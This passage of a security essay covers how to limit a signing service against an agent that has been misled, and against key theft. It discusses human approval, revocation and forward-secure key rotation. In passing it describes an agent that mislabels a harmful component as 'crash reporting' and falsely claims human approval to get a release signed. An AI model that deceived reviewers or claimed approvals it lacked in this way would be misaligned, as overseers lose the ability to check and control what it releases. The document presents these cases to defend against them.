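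*Beyond Attestation* (Das, 2026) combines a protected counter with permissions that are each tied to one release. The Internet-Draft concerns sensitive information leaving a model's servers, such as the model's internal calculations, but the method would also suit software. A permission could name the package's hash, its version and an expiry time. The service would check the permission and mark it as used in a single step, so two simultaneous requests couldn't both succeed. If the agent changed the package after getting permission, the hash wouldn't match.

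Das also distinguishes a check that blocks a release from a record that someone examines later. A record can help investigators after harmful software has reached users, but it can't stop its release.

Human approval is the only limit in the table likely to stop the harmful version 4.2. The reviewer must look at the actual changes and the hash that the service calculated, because the misled agent might describe the new component as "crash reporting". The service must also verify the reviewer's own signature or login, and shouldn't accept an agent's statement that somebody approved the release. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026), which studies false claims of approval among cooperating agents, recommends explicit authorisation checks for protected actions.

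If a person takes 20 minutes to review each release, one release a week adds little work. A company that made 200 releases a day would need almost 67 hours of review daily, and its reviewers would probably start approving requests without reading them. Human approval therefore suits public releases and payments, but not the millions of replies that a chat service tags automatically.

### Detecting misuse and revoking the key

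The signing service should record every request on a machine that the agent can't alter. If the agent misused the service but nobody copied the key, this record lists every bad signature. The company can then withdraw the bad releases, fix the agent's permissions and keep the key.

A thief with a copy of the key can sign without using the service, so those signatures won't be in its record. If the company finds a valid signature with no matching entry, it should assume that somebody has stolen the key. It then has to revoke the key by getting everyone to stop accepting it. With a MAC, that may mean updating only the developer's own servers, but with a public signature, the change has to reach every user's computer.

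OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) shows how disruptive even a suspected theft can be. In March 2026, malicious code ran in a system that had access to the certificate for signing OpenAI's Mac apps. OpenAI concluded that the attackers probably hadn't obtained the certificate but treated it as stolen anyway. It reviewed every past notarisation (an approval from Apple that macOS looks for in new software) and found nothing unexpected. It worked with Apple to block new notarisations under the old certificate.

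OpenAI waited about four weeks after its announcement before fully revoking the certificate, because revocation could stop people from installing or first opening its genuine apps. Mac users had to update their apps in the meantime. macOS would have blocked a fake app by default during the wait, but a user could have overridden the warning. The delay was a reasonable compromise because OpenAI had found no sign of misuse and said it would revoke the certificate sooner if it found any.

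Revocation can also fail without anyone noticing. Cline's developers tried to revoke the exposed publishing credential on 9 February but deleted the wrong one. Their management page showed no active credentials, yet somebody used the exposed one eight days later. Cline now confirms revocation by trying to use the old credential. Its developers also checked every release from the almost two months the weakness existed, comparing the packages with the source code.

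### Changing the key every day

The developer must also decide whether to trust tags made before the theft. With a single MAC key, a thief can put an old date on a new message and give it a valid tag. Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, analyse a way to limit this damage by repeatedly replacing the key. A service could start with a random secret on day 1 and calculate two values from it each day:

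tag key for today = HMAC(today's secret, "tag")

secret for tomorrow = HMAC(today's secret, "next day")

The tag covers the message and the day number. At midnight, the service calculates the new secret and deletes the old secret and tag key. Anyone can do this calculation, but reversing it is infeasible.

Suppose a thief copies the secret at noon on day 55, and the developer discovers the theft on day 60. The tags then fall into three groups:

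- **Days 1 to 54:** The service had already deleted these keys, and the thief can't calculate them. Valid tags from these days remain trustworthy.
- **Days 55 to 60:** The thief has day 55's secret and can calculate the later ones. All tags from these days need other evidence, including those from the morning of day 55, before the theft.
- **Day 61 onwards:** The developer starts again with a new random secret. Continuing the old sequence wouldn't help, because the thief can calculate that too.

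For days 55 to 60, the other evidence could be the service's own record of requests, if the thief couldn't change it. A message is probably genuine if it appears in that record and suspicious if it doesn't. If the developer doesn't know exactly when the theft happened, it has to distrust tags from the earliest day the thief could have had access onward.

The verifier must use the key for the day that a message claims. If the thief labels a message "day 20" and tags it with day 55's key, the verifier should calculate day 20's key, find that the tag doesn't match, and reject the message. The logging program journald, which most Linux systems install by default, failed to make this check for years. *Security Analysis of Forward Secure Log Sealing in Journald*, by Dörre and Ottenhues, showed that journald's checking tool accepted old entries with tags from newer keys, so an intruder could forge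 log entries for any past date.

They also found that an intruder could cut entries from the log without the tool detecting it. Changing keys doesn't prevent deletion, so the verifier must also check that no period is missing. Version 255 of systemd, which includes journald, has fixes for both problems.

Even a correct checker can't identify misuse from before the theft. If an agent got a false message signed on day 30, the message's tag is still valid, so the developer has to find the message in the service's records.

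Changing the key more often leaves fewer genuine tags in doubt. Journald changes its key every 15 minutes by default, and shorter intervals use more processor time, according to *journalctl(1)*, the manual for its viewing tool. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) changes the key after every message, so that an intruder can't erase evidence of the break-in that the system recorded moments earlier. In designs like this, the verifier has to recalculate every key up to the message it wants to check, as *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) points out. With daily keys, reaching day 54 takes only 53 steps, but with a new key for each message, reaching the ten-millionth message takes about ten million. Journald avoids this by using a different mathematical function, which lets the verifier calculate the key for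 any period directly.

### Where the starting secret belongs

To check an old tag, the verifier needs the secret from day 1, from which it can calculate every later key. Anyone who steals this secret can do the same, and days 1 to 54 would then be no safer than the days after them. The verifier must therefore keep the secret on a separate machine from the service that makes the tags. Journald's manual likewise tells administrators to store the verification key outside the computer that produces the log. Backups must not contain the deleted keys.

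This works well for a company's record of signing requests, which an auditor might check once a month on an offline machine. Reasoning blocks are harder to handle this way, because a provider checks them whenever a conversation continues. If a customer returns on day 60 to a conversation from day 50, the servers need day 50's key immediately.

The provider could put the starting secret in a separate checking service that only reports whether a tag is valid. That service would always be online, and a break-in there would expose every day's key. Alternatively, the servers could keep only the latest seven tag keys. A theft on day 55 would expose the keys from day 49 onwards, but tags from days 1 to 48 would remain trustworthy. Customers who returned after more than a week would lose their earlier reasoning.

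### Fixed keys, daily keys and public logs

A public transparency log, like the one Sigstore uses for checkpoints, can also establish that a signature is older than the theft. Suppose the developer uses one private signing key throughout, and users accept only signatures with a log entry. A thief who steals the key on day 55 can sign anything, but can't add an entry dated day 20.

| | One unchanging MAC key | A new MAC key each day | Signatures in a public log |
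|---|---|---|---|
| Tags or signatures dated days 1 to 54 | Need other evidence | Trustworthy | Trustworthy if the log entry is that old |
| Tags or signatures dated days 55 to 60 | Need other evidence | Need other evidence | The developer can review every entry in the log |
| Who can check them | Anyone with the secret key | Anyone with the starting secret | Anyone |
| What the developer must protect | The key | The current and starting secrets | The private key |

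As with checkpoints, a public log suits releases that strangers need to verify, while daily keys are better for private records. The log also depends on its operator not changing old dates, though outsiders who keep copies of it can detect such changes.

A developer with millions of private records can still use a public log by publishing one value a day, the root of a hash tree covering that day's tags. Proving that one tag was among ten million takes 24 hashes, or 768 bytes. If an unchanging MAC key were then stolen, the tags made with it before the theft would remain trustworthy, as long as someone had kept the proofs.
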